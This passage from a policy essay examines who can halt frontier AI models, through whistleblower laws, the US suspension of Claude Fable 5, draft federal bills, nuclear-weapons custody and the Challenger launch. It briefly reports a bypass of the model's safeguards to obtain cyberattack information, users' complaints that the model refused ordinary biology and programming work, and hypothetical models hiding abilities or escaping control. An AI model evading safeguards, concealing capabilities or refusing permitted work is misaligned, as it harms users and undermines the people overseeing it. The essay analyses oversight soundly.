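### Employees who report dangers

An outside regulator depends heavily on people inside the company to tell it where to look. SB 53 protects employees who tell a regulator or their employer about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about violations of the law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. The new protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include most safety reviewers.

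Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and normally share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. At OpenAI, these reports partly make up for the board's loss of automatic access to safety documents, but only when an employee files one.

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October would probably have had trouble relying on this law. OpenAI objected to their contacts with outside safety organisations, which are neither regulators nor their employer. The researchers had warned managers about future model designs, but a court might not accept that making models harder to monitor is a specific and substantial danger. Their case suggests that the law protects an employee who reports an urgent problem to the attorney general much better than one who asks an outside expert whether there is a problem.

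MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reported that New York dropped whistleblower protection and third-party audits from the final RAISE Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reported that Illinois requires confidential reporting channels and protects employees who use them. These protections help staff report that executives overruled them, but they don't delay the release.

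### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was built on the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which a smaller group of customers received with some safeguards removed, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The model was especially good at finding weaknesses in software. Fable 5's safeguards blocked certain cybersecurity and biology requests, and Anthropic had judged those safeguards good enough for a general release. The Trump administration had tried and failed to prevent the release, according to an Axios report cited in Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*.

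On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't reliably tell foreign users from American ones in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody within hours.

Lutnick cited national security, but Anthropic said his letter gave no specific details. The company understood that officials had heard of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that researchers at Amazon had used the model to get information about carrying out a cyberattack, and that this led to the order.

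Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and point out its flaws. It said other companies' models could do the same and that defenders used them for this every day. It disputed that a narrow weakness justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It also objected to the procedure. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so under a statute, through a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

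The objection about procedure is stronger than the technical one. Other models may well have found the same flaw, but a model better at finding flaws could still have been more dangerous across many pieces of software. Anthropic also had a large commercial interest in playing the problem down. The government could have settled much of this by sharing its evidence with the company in confidence, but apparently didn't before acting.

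Export controls normally govern the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that Lutnick had extended them to cover the mere use of a model, and that the government's authority to do this was legally doubtful. Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

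An export control is also a poor tool for stopping a dangerous model. Lutnick's order didn't forbid Americans from using Fable 5, and an American can carry out a cyberattack as easily as a foreigner. The shutdown affected all users only because Anthropic couldn't separate them by nationality, and a company that could do so could have kept serving its American customers.

After two weeks of negotiations, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back on 26 June for selected government organisations. Anthropic agreed to work with the government on standards for assessing the security of AI models. It added safeguards against the method the Amazon researchers had used, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, with some cybersecurity requests now going to an older, less capable model. Some users complained that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions and ordinary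 programming tasks, and Anthropic promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate work.

This case meets the test for constraint, which most of the disputes inside companies did not. Anthropic's executives wanted to keep selling the model, and the government made them stop and change it. A developer's approval is therefore no longer enough if federal officials disagree. The effect extended beyond Anthropic, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models went through a government-mandated preview before their wider release in July. But nobody has published evidence that the new safeguards made the public safer, and reviewers at other companies learned little about what would satisfy the government next time.

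Lutnick's order constrained the government's own use of the models much less. According to the Miami Herald, the *Financial Times* had reported a few days earlier that the National Security Agency was using Mythos for offensive cyberattacks. The order didn't apply to American officials, and government organisations were the first customers to get Mythos 5 back.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Unlike the Fable 5 order a few months earlier, it relies on companies to control themselves.

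The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. It may still help safety staff somewhat, because an employee who wants an auditor to see a test result can now cite a document that the chief executive signed at the White House. But executives who ignored their auditor would risk only embarrassment and perhaps Trump's anger, and he has strongly opposed slowing the industry down.

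Amodei wrote in November that the accord called for steps similar to his own proposal for evaluators inside companies. He welcomed it, but warned that even one company breaking its voluntary commitments could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Seven months before signing the accord, his company, Anthropic, had dropped its promise to pause.

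### Who should be able to halt a model?

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the EU. The United States has no equivalent law written for AI, though several members of Congress want to create one.

The main bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted another bill on catastrophic risks. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and ban "superintelligent" AI.

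Anthropic wrote its own bill, based on its *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), and circulated it privately. Politico obtained the draft that October. Under the bill, independent evaluators would assess developers and report any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could not stop a model itself and would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

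The government would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticised this threshold as very high. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control, so large-scale fraud would not count.

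Critics objected even more to the procedure. The judge would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI complained that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model running (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

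Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, pointed out that the Commerce Secretary would have to approve each case personally and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. Each order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its case again to renew it. Keeping a model off the market for six months would therefore take four successful court cases. Wiblin also doubted that a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would count as "present or impending" danger under the draft.

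The draft's worst flaw is that the department might have to wait until a disaster is close before it can go to court. Safety staff are most useful when they find a danger early, before anyone can say when it will cause harm. If a reviewer warned that a model in training was learning to hide its abilities, executives could carry on while the department waited, even if every reviewer in the company agreed with the warning.

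Anthropic's caution is understandable after its year with the Trump administration. A judge who had to see evidence would probably have refused an order as thinly explained as the one against Fable 5. But the company could keep judicial review and still drop the requirement that the danger be imminent. Wiblin suggests also letting state attorneys general petition the court, so that a Commerce Secretary friendly to the industry could not block every case. He believes the White House would keep its export controls, so the draft might not protect Anthropic from another order like the one in June.

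The draft would also override much of the state legislation on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Hashim argues that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, because it is written to prevent states and their courts from suspending a model over a catastrophic risk. Wiblin noticed that a drafting gap in the leaked text would leave that power in place, though the text seemed intended to remove it.

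Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised changes within days. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough". According to Wiblin, the company offered to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate emergency shutdown systems, but not let them halt models.

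Amodei's essay of 30 November takes a broader view than the draft. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants the authorities to be able to use a clearly defined procedure to block a model's release, training or internal use if it poses an unacceptable risk to society. They could also stop a model that passed a set level of ability without matching safeguards, and an agency could extend the waiting period he proposed for using new models to build their successors. He also wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, which is hard to reconcile with the October draft.

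But the essay is an outline, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei gives no concrete values for his thresholds. "Unacceptable risk" could be much easier to prove than the draft's imminent catastrophe, or it could mean the same thing in more general words. It is unclear whether Anthropic has rewritten the provisions on stop orders to match the essay.

The FRONTIER Act is also changing. On 19 November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Democrats will control the House from January, which makes her version more likely to advance there. In early December, Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law, and Keith (2026) described continuing disagreement over how much power the states should keep in *Panelists Debate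 Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. If Congress overrides state laws on audits, Illinois may never carry out its first audit.

A new power to halt models might not constrain the military at all. Under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Secretary could ask a judge for an order, and the president, who commands the armed forces, can fire the Secretary. If the president wanted a model for a war and the developer's reviewers thought it unsafe, the Secretary would be very unlikely to ask for one.

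## Did civilian custody of nuclear weapons control the military?

In the summer of 1945, some of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb tried and failed to influence how the US government would use it. Congress then created a stronger check by giving a civilian agency custody of the finished bombs. From 1947, the armed forces had to obtain bombs from that agency before they could use them. This is the closest precedent for a developer that keeps a powerful model on its own computers and lets a military customer use it there. The arrangement formally lasted twenty years, but the agency had lost most of its power over the bombs well before it ended.

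### The scientists' report and petition

Seven scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, part of the Manhattan Project that developed the atomic bomb, finished *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) on 11 June 1945. They argued that dropping the bomb on Japan without warning would horrify other countries and could ruin the chance of an international agreement to control nuclear weapons. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. They wrote that the United States could still use it on Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

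They also argued that even if such an agreement were hopeless, the country should delay using the bomb, because the first use would start an arms race and waiting would give it a bigger lead. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

The Chicago group addressed its report to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), his advisory group, the Interim Committee, had concluded on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. The Chicago group had formed only after hearing of that conclusion. Four senior scientists on the project then considered a demonstration and told the government that they could think of none likely to end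 the war. Stimson could therefore reject the Chicago group's advice with the support of eminent physicists.

Franck and colleagues did not claim any power to decide. They wrote that they did not "presume to speak authoritatively" on national policy, but that knowing of the danger obliged them to offer suggestions. Even so, a military censor rewrote the report's statement that the decision should not be left "to military tacticians alone" and inked out another sentence completely.

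Leo Szilard, one of the seven, later organised a petition to President Truman. Seventy scientists signed the version dated 17 July. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels, which included General Leslie Groves, the project's military head. It reached Stimson's office around 1 August, while Truman was abroad. Truman apparently never saw it, and an American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

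By the time of Szilard's petition, the Army needed very little more from the Chicago scientists. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a once-secret account of these years by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), begins with a receipt that an Army general signed on 13 July 1945, four days before the date on the petition, to take formal possession of the plutonium for the first test. Even if all seventy signatories had then resigned, the Army would still have had its bombs. OpenAI's employees, by contrast, prevailed over their board in 2023 because the company needed their future work.

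### How the services obtained the bombs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), run by five civilians, to develop, manufacture and keep nuclear weapons. The Army handed over its stockpile at the end of that year. But the Act also let the president order the AEC to deliver weapons to the armed forces whenever he thought national defence required it, so the AEC kept custody only as long as he allowed it.

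The armed services began asking for the bombs almost at once. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Truman heard both sides. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, argued that separating custody from use risked confusion and delay if an enemy attacked, and that the people who would drop the bomb had to know it well. David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, replied that the bomb was not just another weapon, and that the commission's experts could maintain and improve it better than soldiers could. Forrestal recorded Truman saying that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant-colonel" deciding when to drop one (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975, *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning*). Truman left the bombs with the commission, and told Forrestal privately that the coming election had influenced him.

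Truman did constrain the services when he refused to give them the bombs they wanted. Lilienthal persuaded him to refuse but did not make the decision himself.

The commission could not look after its weapons without military help. At one storage site, Baker, it had 11 employees alongside about 500 military personnel, who guarded, inspected and maintained the bombs under the commission's supervision. According to the Defense Department's history, the commission had no plan for doing the work any other way.

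Early bombs came in two parts, a large casing with explosives and a small nuclear capsule, so presidents could hand them over in pieces. Without the capsule, a bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion. After the Korean War began in 1950, Truman gave the services non-nuclear parts to store in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers, while the commission kept the capsules at home. In April 1951 he approved the transfer of nine complete bombs. Gordon Dean, by then the commission's chairman, somehow learned of the request and telephoned the White House, but Truman had already decided.

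President Eisenhower went much further in transferring weapons to the military. In 1953 he let the services have capsules to match the parts they held on Guam and aboard ships, and from late 1954 he spread complete weapons among bases at home and overseas. For a few years he kept bombs above 600 kilotons, about forty times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, in the commission's custody even when they were on military bases. In 1959 he gave the services custody of those too.

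The table shows the stockpile at the end of selected fiscal years. The figures up to 1959 come from Wainstein and colleagues, and the 1966 figures are planned levels from the Defense Department's history.

| Year | Held by the commission | Held by the military | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 169 | 0 | 100% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 99% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 66% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 61% |
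| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 46% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 32% |
| 1966 | About 1,800 | The rest | About 6% |

The Defense Department's history puts the military's share after the 1959 transfer at about 82%, not 68%. The higher figure may include weapons that Eisenhower had approved for transfer but the commission had not yet delivered.

The commission had less control than its share of the stockpile suggests. In 1955 it still held two-thirds of the weapons, but the services held 781, sixty times as many as the whole country had in 1947. They could have fought a nuclear war without asking the commission for more. In 1959 the commission had far less control than when it held the entire stockpile, even though it held more bombs than it ever had in that period.

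The commission's custody could still slow things down in Washington. In January 1961, four days before leaving office, Eisenhower signed an order transferring more weapons. The commission told his successor, John F. Kennedy, that it would wait before carrying out the order so he could review it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, protested. Kennedy approved most of the plan in May but held back additional weapons meant for allied forces. Production was so far behind schedule that the delay had little effect on the military overall, though planners thought it serious for the main strategic war plan. This is the best example of the commission's custody making a difference, which it did by giving a new president time to change his predecessor's decision.

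The commission itself asked to give up the last 1,800 weapons in its custody. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed this in July 1966 because keeping them no longer served a practical purpose and giving them up would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson agreed in February 1967, and the two sides signed the new arrangements that March.

### A custodian who could not refuse

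In May 1948 the committee that represented the armed services to the commission listed what custody involved. A custodian had to account for the weapons, guard them, inspect them, repair them where possible, and make them available for training and research. The list did not include a right to decide whether anyone could take the weapons.

This omission became important in 1955, when the commission sent small groups of civilian custodians to military bases to look after the most powerful bombs. Nobody could put a nuclear capsule into one of these bombs without a custodian's approval and presence, but this rule did not apply once the president's plan for emergency transfers took effect. The custodians also relied largely on the military's communications to reach the commission.

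A new agreement in May 1956 made emergency transfers automatic. If the commander of continental air defence, or the head of another major command, declared a defence emergency, the custodians were notified through military channels and had to start handing over every finished weapon. The transfer did not require specific approval from the president. A custodian who doubted the emergency had no right to wait, and he would have had to object on a base full of armed soldiers who were not under his command.

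From early 1957 the commission used military officers instead of civilians as its custodians wherever the services had these bombs. The commanding officer of a bomber base became the commission's representative there, so in an emergency he would have released the bombs to himself. Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, had argued that officers would be "equally amenable to orders" about handling the weapons. He was probably right, but a separate custodian is supposed to be someone who does not take orders from the person who wants the weapon.

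The agreement changed again in March 1960. By then it covered only the weapons left in storage. The Joint Chiefs or someone above them had to order the transfer, and the order had to include a code word that the commission and the Defense Department had chosen together. Once the site commander presented a signed certificate with the right word, the custodian had to release the weapons immediately. A custodian could therefore stop an officer who was acting without orders, but not the Joint Chiefs.

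The military had good reasons for wanting this arrangement. In 1953 the commission estimated that a presidential transfer order would reach its storage plants in twelve minutes, but the Pentagon replied that this assumed ideal conditions. A practice alert in June 1955 revealed potentially serious delays. With Soviet bombers a few hours away, a custodian who hesitated might have left the bombs on the ground for the enemy to destroy. Even after the handover, the military still needed the president's permission to use most of the weapons.

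### Armed aircraft on NATO bases

In December 1957 the United States offered to keep nuclear warheads in Europe for its NATO allies. Allied crews would operate the aircraft and missiles, and Americans would keep custody of the warheads until war came. Under the working definition of custody, obtaining a weapon without authorisation should take "an act of force".

How much an American custodian could physically withhold depended on the weapon. For slower systems, such as artillery, he kept the nuclear capsule or an arming plug separate from the weapon and would insert it when the order came. For the Nike Hercules anti-aircraft missile, he kept the arming plug and the motor igniters and controlled the firing console. For some longer-range missiles, which had to be ready within minutes, the Pentagon thought it impractical to remove anything, but the custodian held one of the two keys needed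 to launch them.

Congress worried most about the alert aircraft. In January 1960 NATO's supreme commander decided to put some allied aircraft on fifteen-minute alert with complete American bombs attached, and the procedures took effect that July. Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for both houses, disagreed about whether this was legal. Senator Clinton Anderson thought the United States was sharing possession as soon as a bomb was on an allied aircraft, while Representative Chet Holifield thought it lost custody only when the aircraft took off. The Pentagon and the State Department maintained that the arrangements were lawful.

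Holifield led a group of members to the bases in late 1960. Their report, which the Defense Department's history quotes at length, expressed "serious doubts" that the alert procedures were consistent with the law. In 1958 the Pentagon had assured Congress that it would keep nuclear components separate from the aircraft and missiles that carried them, but it had since abandoned that practice without promptly telling the committee. American soldiers still guarded the weapons but had only limited possession of them. The members wanted the government either to keep real possession or to ask Congress to change the law.

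They also recommended a technical remedy, a permissive action link on every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe. The report reached Washington as Kennedy took office and began reviewing nuclear policy. The Defense Department's historians thought the report might have dealt "the decisive blow" to the department's control over the weapons.

### Coded locks

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without a code held elsewhere. The older safeguard was to store a vital part separately, which took time to fetch and fit. Headquarters can send a code in seconds, so a bomb can be loaded on an aircraft waiting at the end of a runway while nobody on the base, including the pilot, can arm it.

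The lock also keeps working if a lone custodian gives in to the soldiers around him. A service that a developer runs itself offers a similar safeguard, provided that the customer can't switch it off.

Locks on nuclear weapons took years to arrive. In July 1961 Marvin Stern, a Pentagon research official, proposed mechanical and electronic interlocks, but the electronic kind was still years from development, according to a State Department memorandum described in OpEdNews' *The U S Nuclear Presence*. Kennedy ordered locks called permissive action links for weapons in NATO Europe in June 1962. In a directive three years later, the president was still telling the services to fit them there "at the earliest practicable date", starting with the weapons on alert.

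Some of the delay in installing coded locks was technical, but many officers also disliked them. They worried that a lock might jam, or that a code might never arrive if an attack destroyed the headquarters that held it. They could also take the locks as a sign that civilians did not trust them. Officers found locks easier to accept in Europe, where the obvious purpose was to stop allied crews from using the weapons without authorization. The Navy kept coded locks off its ballistic missile submarines until the 1990s, preferring to require several crew members to act together.

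The best-known story about this resistance is disputed. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for US-based Minuteman missiles, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept their launch codes set to eight zeros until 1977. He said its commanders feared a delayed launch more than an unauthorised one. In 2014 the Air Force told Congress that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. Blair had worked with the missiles. The Air Force had the records, but it also had a reputation to protect. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. If Blair was right, civilians had a lock installed to restrain the Air Force, and the Air Force made it useless by the code it chose. Control would then depend as much on who sets the code as on whether there is a lock.

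### Always and never

Commanders want a nuclear weapon that always works when the president orders its use, and everyone wants it never to work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Most measures that make a weapon more dependable also make accidental or unauthorized use more likely, and vice versa.

Suppose an officer fails to carry out a valid order 5% of the time, and fires without an order in one crisis out of a thousand. If either of two such officers can fire alone, a valid order goes unexecuted only 0.25% of the time, but the chance of an unauthorised launch in a crisis doubles to about 0.2%. If both must agree, that chance falls to one in a million, but a valid order goes unexecuted nearly 10% of the time. These figures are invented and assume that the officers make mistakes independently. A false report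 of an attack would reach both, so requiring two people gives less protection than calculated here.

Feaver distinguished two ways for civilians to manage the dilemma. Under assertive control, they keep the weapons or the codes and interfere in military operations so that nobody acts without permission. Under delegative control, they trust the military to be disciplined and give it what it needs to act quickly. The commission's custody in the 1940s was assertive, Eisenhower's transfers were delegative, and Kennedy's locks partly restored assertive control.

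Eisenhower also delegated some of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 1956 he authorised their use in advance for the air defence of the United States, under rules of engagement that the Secretaries of Defense and State approved. By the end of 1959 he had also approved instructions, kept secret for decades, that let a few senior commanders retaliate with nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president in time.

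Without an arrangement like this, an enemy might have been able to prevent retaliation by killing the president and cutting his communications. An enemy who knew that commanders could retaliate anyway was probably less tempted to launch a surprise attack. But the commanders had to judge for themselves whether an attack had really happened and whether there was still time to find the president. They were most likely to face those decisions when radar, radio and news reports were least reliable.

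Advance authority to fire also limits what a coded lock can achieve. A commander who may fire when he hears nothing from Washington needs either the code or a weapon without a lock, so a lock can't stop him if he wrongly believes he is under attack. The policy review that Kennedy approved in April 1961 barred local commanders in Europe from using nuclear weapons, even in self-defence, without explicit authority from the president or from "those to whom his authority had been transmitted", a phrase that left room for delegation.

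### Whom each arrangement could stop

| Arrangement | Whom it could stop | Whom it could not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian custody before 1950 | Services that wanted bombs without the president's consent | The president |
| Custodians on military bases | An officer acting without orders | A senior commander who declared an emergency; later, the Joint Chiefs |
| Coded locks | Allied crews, thieves, and American crews without the code | Anyone who held the code |
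| Presidential authority | In law, any officer without permission | The president, and officers with advance authority |

Presidential authority was the only one of these controls that lasted through the whole period, and for many weapons in the late 1950s it was nearly the only control. It defined what officers were allowed to do, and no American officer is known to have used a nuclear weapon without permission. That is good evidence of discipline, though no commander ever had to decide during a nuclear attack whether he could still reach the president. Custody and codes protected the president's authority by making disobedience physically difficult. Codes were the better protection because they let the military keep the weapons.

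These arrangements could not have helped the scientists of 1945, who objected to what Truman was about to order and were not worried that an officer would disobey him. Every later safeguard existed to make sure that the president's orders prevailed. A company's safety reviewers face the same difficulty when the chief executive wants to launch a model. Strict access controls and two-person rules can stop an employee from releasing it without permission, but they don't help the reviewers stop the executive who grants that permission.

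## Why did engineers' objections fail to stop launches and aircraft approvals, and where did they hold?

The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 were in a much stronger position than the atomic scientists of 1945. They worked for Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets. NASA required the company to certify in writing that the boosters were fit to fly. The night before the launch, a senior NASA engineer said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol did advise against launching, but its managers then changed their minds.

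### The night before the Challenger launch

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments against hot gas. Since 1982 NASA had listed this seal among the parts that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the launch site in Florida would be far below freezing overnight and about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) used testimony to reconstruct what followed. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, asked his colleagues to recommend a safe launch temperature and told them this should be an engineering decision, not a management one.

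The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal experts, argued that cold would harden the rubber O-rings and make them slower to seal the joint, like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. His main evidence came from the coldest flight so far, a year earlier, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C). Hot gas had got past the first seal and left jet-black grease around as much as 110 degrees of arc on the joint. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had leaked much more, but he could not quantify the danger, though he had been trying since October to get better data.

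Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F, because the company had no flight experience at lower temperatures. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programmes, agreed. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, answered that the data did not change NASA's reasons for thinking the joint safe. An O-ring had sealed in time in two tests at 30°F, though neither test used a real joint. Mulloy also complained, perhaps only to the people with him in Florida, that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall centre, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection.

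Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues, and they took about thirty. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again with a sketch and photographs, but gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend the launch. The managers argued that, by their calculations, the first O-ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and they expected the second to seal if the first did not.

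At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the new recommendation. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. McDonald kept arguing against the launch after the call ended. Mulloy then phoned the manager of the whole shuttle programme about rough seas that might delay recovery of the boosters, but did not mention the dispute about the seals. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next morning, killing all seven people on board. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit.

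Thiokol's power to withhold approval was close to a veto, since Hardy was ready to accept a refusal. But the engineers did not control that power, because their managers could withdraw the objection on the company's behalf, and NASA was a major customer.

### When doubt became a reason to launch

In his final message, Kilminster accepted that the cold was a concern but called the data inconclusive. The data had been just as inconclusive two hours earlier, when Thiokol had treated the lack of evidence as a reason to wait. The burden of proof shifted when Mulloy and Hardy rejected the reasoning behind the recommendation Lund had presented. Until then, Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. Lund later testified that on that evening "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He realised only days afterwards that the roles had switched.

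The same evidence can lead to opposite decisions depending on who has to prove what. Suppose engineers can say only that the chance of losing the shuttle is between 1% and 20% (these numbers are invented). NASA has to wait if it flies only when the evidence shows a risk below 0.1%, but it launches if it waits only when the evidence shows that a loss is more likely than not. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that Boisjoly could never have proved that the seals would fail, because five of them held.

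Mulloy was right to test the argument. The leak at 75°F was a fair objection, and an agency that stopped for every unquantified worry would seldom fly. But even a delay of several days would have done little harm compared with the deaths of seven people, and in a first call that afternoon Thiokol had suggested waiting only until midday or the afternoon of the next day.

Something similar happened the next morning over ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the orbiter (the part that carries the crew), told NASA it could not assure a safe launch because it did not know where the ice would go. NASA's own engineers had calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter, and the programme manager did not take Rockwell's statement as a refusal. The commission agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous and found that ice did not cause the accident, but it also thought NASA had seemed to want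 proof that the launch was unsafe. A reviewer who says "we can't assure you that this is safe" may think he has refused, while someone who wants to go ahead may take it only as a caution.

### Pressure or habit?

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging and "in order to accommodate a major customer". In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the launch was a disastrous mistake by people who did not think they were breaking any rule. She recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that NASA had first looked to her like "a typical case of misconduct".

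Vaughan's explanation is the "normalization of deviance", in which engineers and managers find a reason to tolerate one unwelcome result, which then becomes the standard for judging the next. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary by a US health agency, says she also blamed the way parts of the organisation kept knowledge to themselves. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, she argues that the threat of punishment therefore does little to deter people who regard what they are doing as normal.

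The years before the accident fit this account well. In February 1985, NASA's booster managers expected no more than 0.070 inches of erosion on the first O-ring of another joint, at the rocket's nozzle, and 0.004 inches on the second. A flight that April had 0.171 inches on the first and 0.032 on the second. In response, NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal finding that a problem is serious enough to justify not launching, and Mulloy then waived it for six consecutive flights. Boisjoly himself had been comfortable flying with some erosion in normal temperatures. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), the Rogers Commission also found that managers at both organisations had come to see the seal problem as "an acceptable flight risk". Its explanation and Vaughan's are therefore closer than they first seem.

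Habit doesn't explain the last evening nearly as well. Thiokol's engineers had not grown used to launching at 26°F, and they were united against it. Lund and Kilminster agreed with them at first, then abandoned them within about half an hour of hearing that NASA was displeased. Nobody had grown used to that much ice on the pad either, yet NASA again seemed to want proof of danger. Mason denied that NASA's remarks had made much difference to him, though he had good reason to deny it. Lund's account is more ambiguous. He said Hardy's reaction had made him wonder what he had missed, and a respected customer's confidence can change an engineer's judgment without any threat.

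The two explanations are most convincing together. Habit explains why NASA was still flying with a joint that both organisations knew was leaking, and pressure explains why Thiokol withdrew its objection. They call for different remedies. Protecting Boisjoly from his managers might have stopped this launch, but it would not have stopped the earlier waivers, because few people objected to them. Preventing those would have required someone outside the booster project who still held the joint to its original standard.

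### NASA's safety offices and the loss of Columbia

NASA had safety offices that were supposed to do this, but nobody thought to invite them to the teleconference. The Rogers Commission found that the offices at two NASA centres answered to the organisations whose work they checked. At headquarters, the chief engineer had one employee who spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's safety and reliability, and another who spent a tenth. NASA had cut safety staff after declaring the shuttle "operational" in 1982, even though the shuttle was flying more often. The O-ring trend was easy to find in NASA's records, but nobody had put the figures together. Only one of the first nine flights had a problem with the joints between booster segments, compared with more than half of the next sixteen.

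Safety staff also contributed to this neglect. In 1983 NASA stopped requiring its booster and other project managers to report most flight safety problems to the shuttle programme manager. The director of safety at the Johnson centre had proposed the change to streamline the system.

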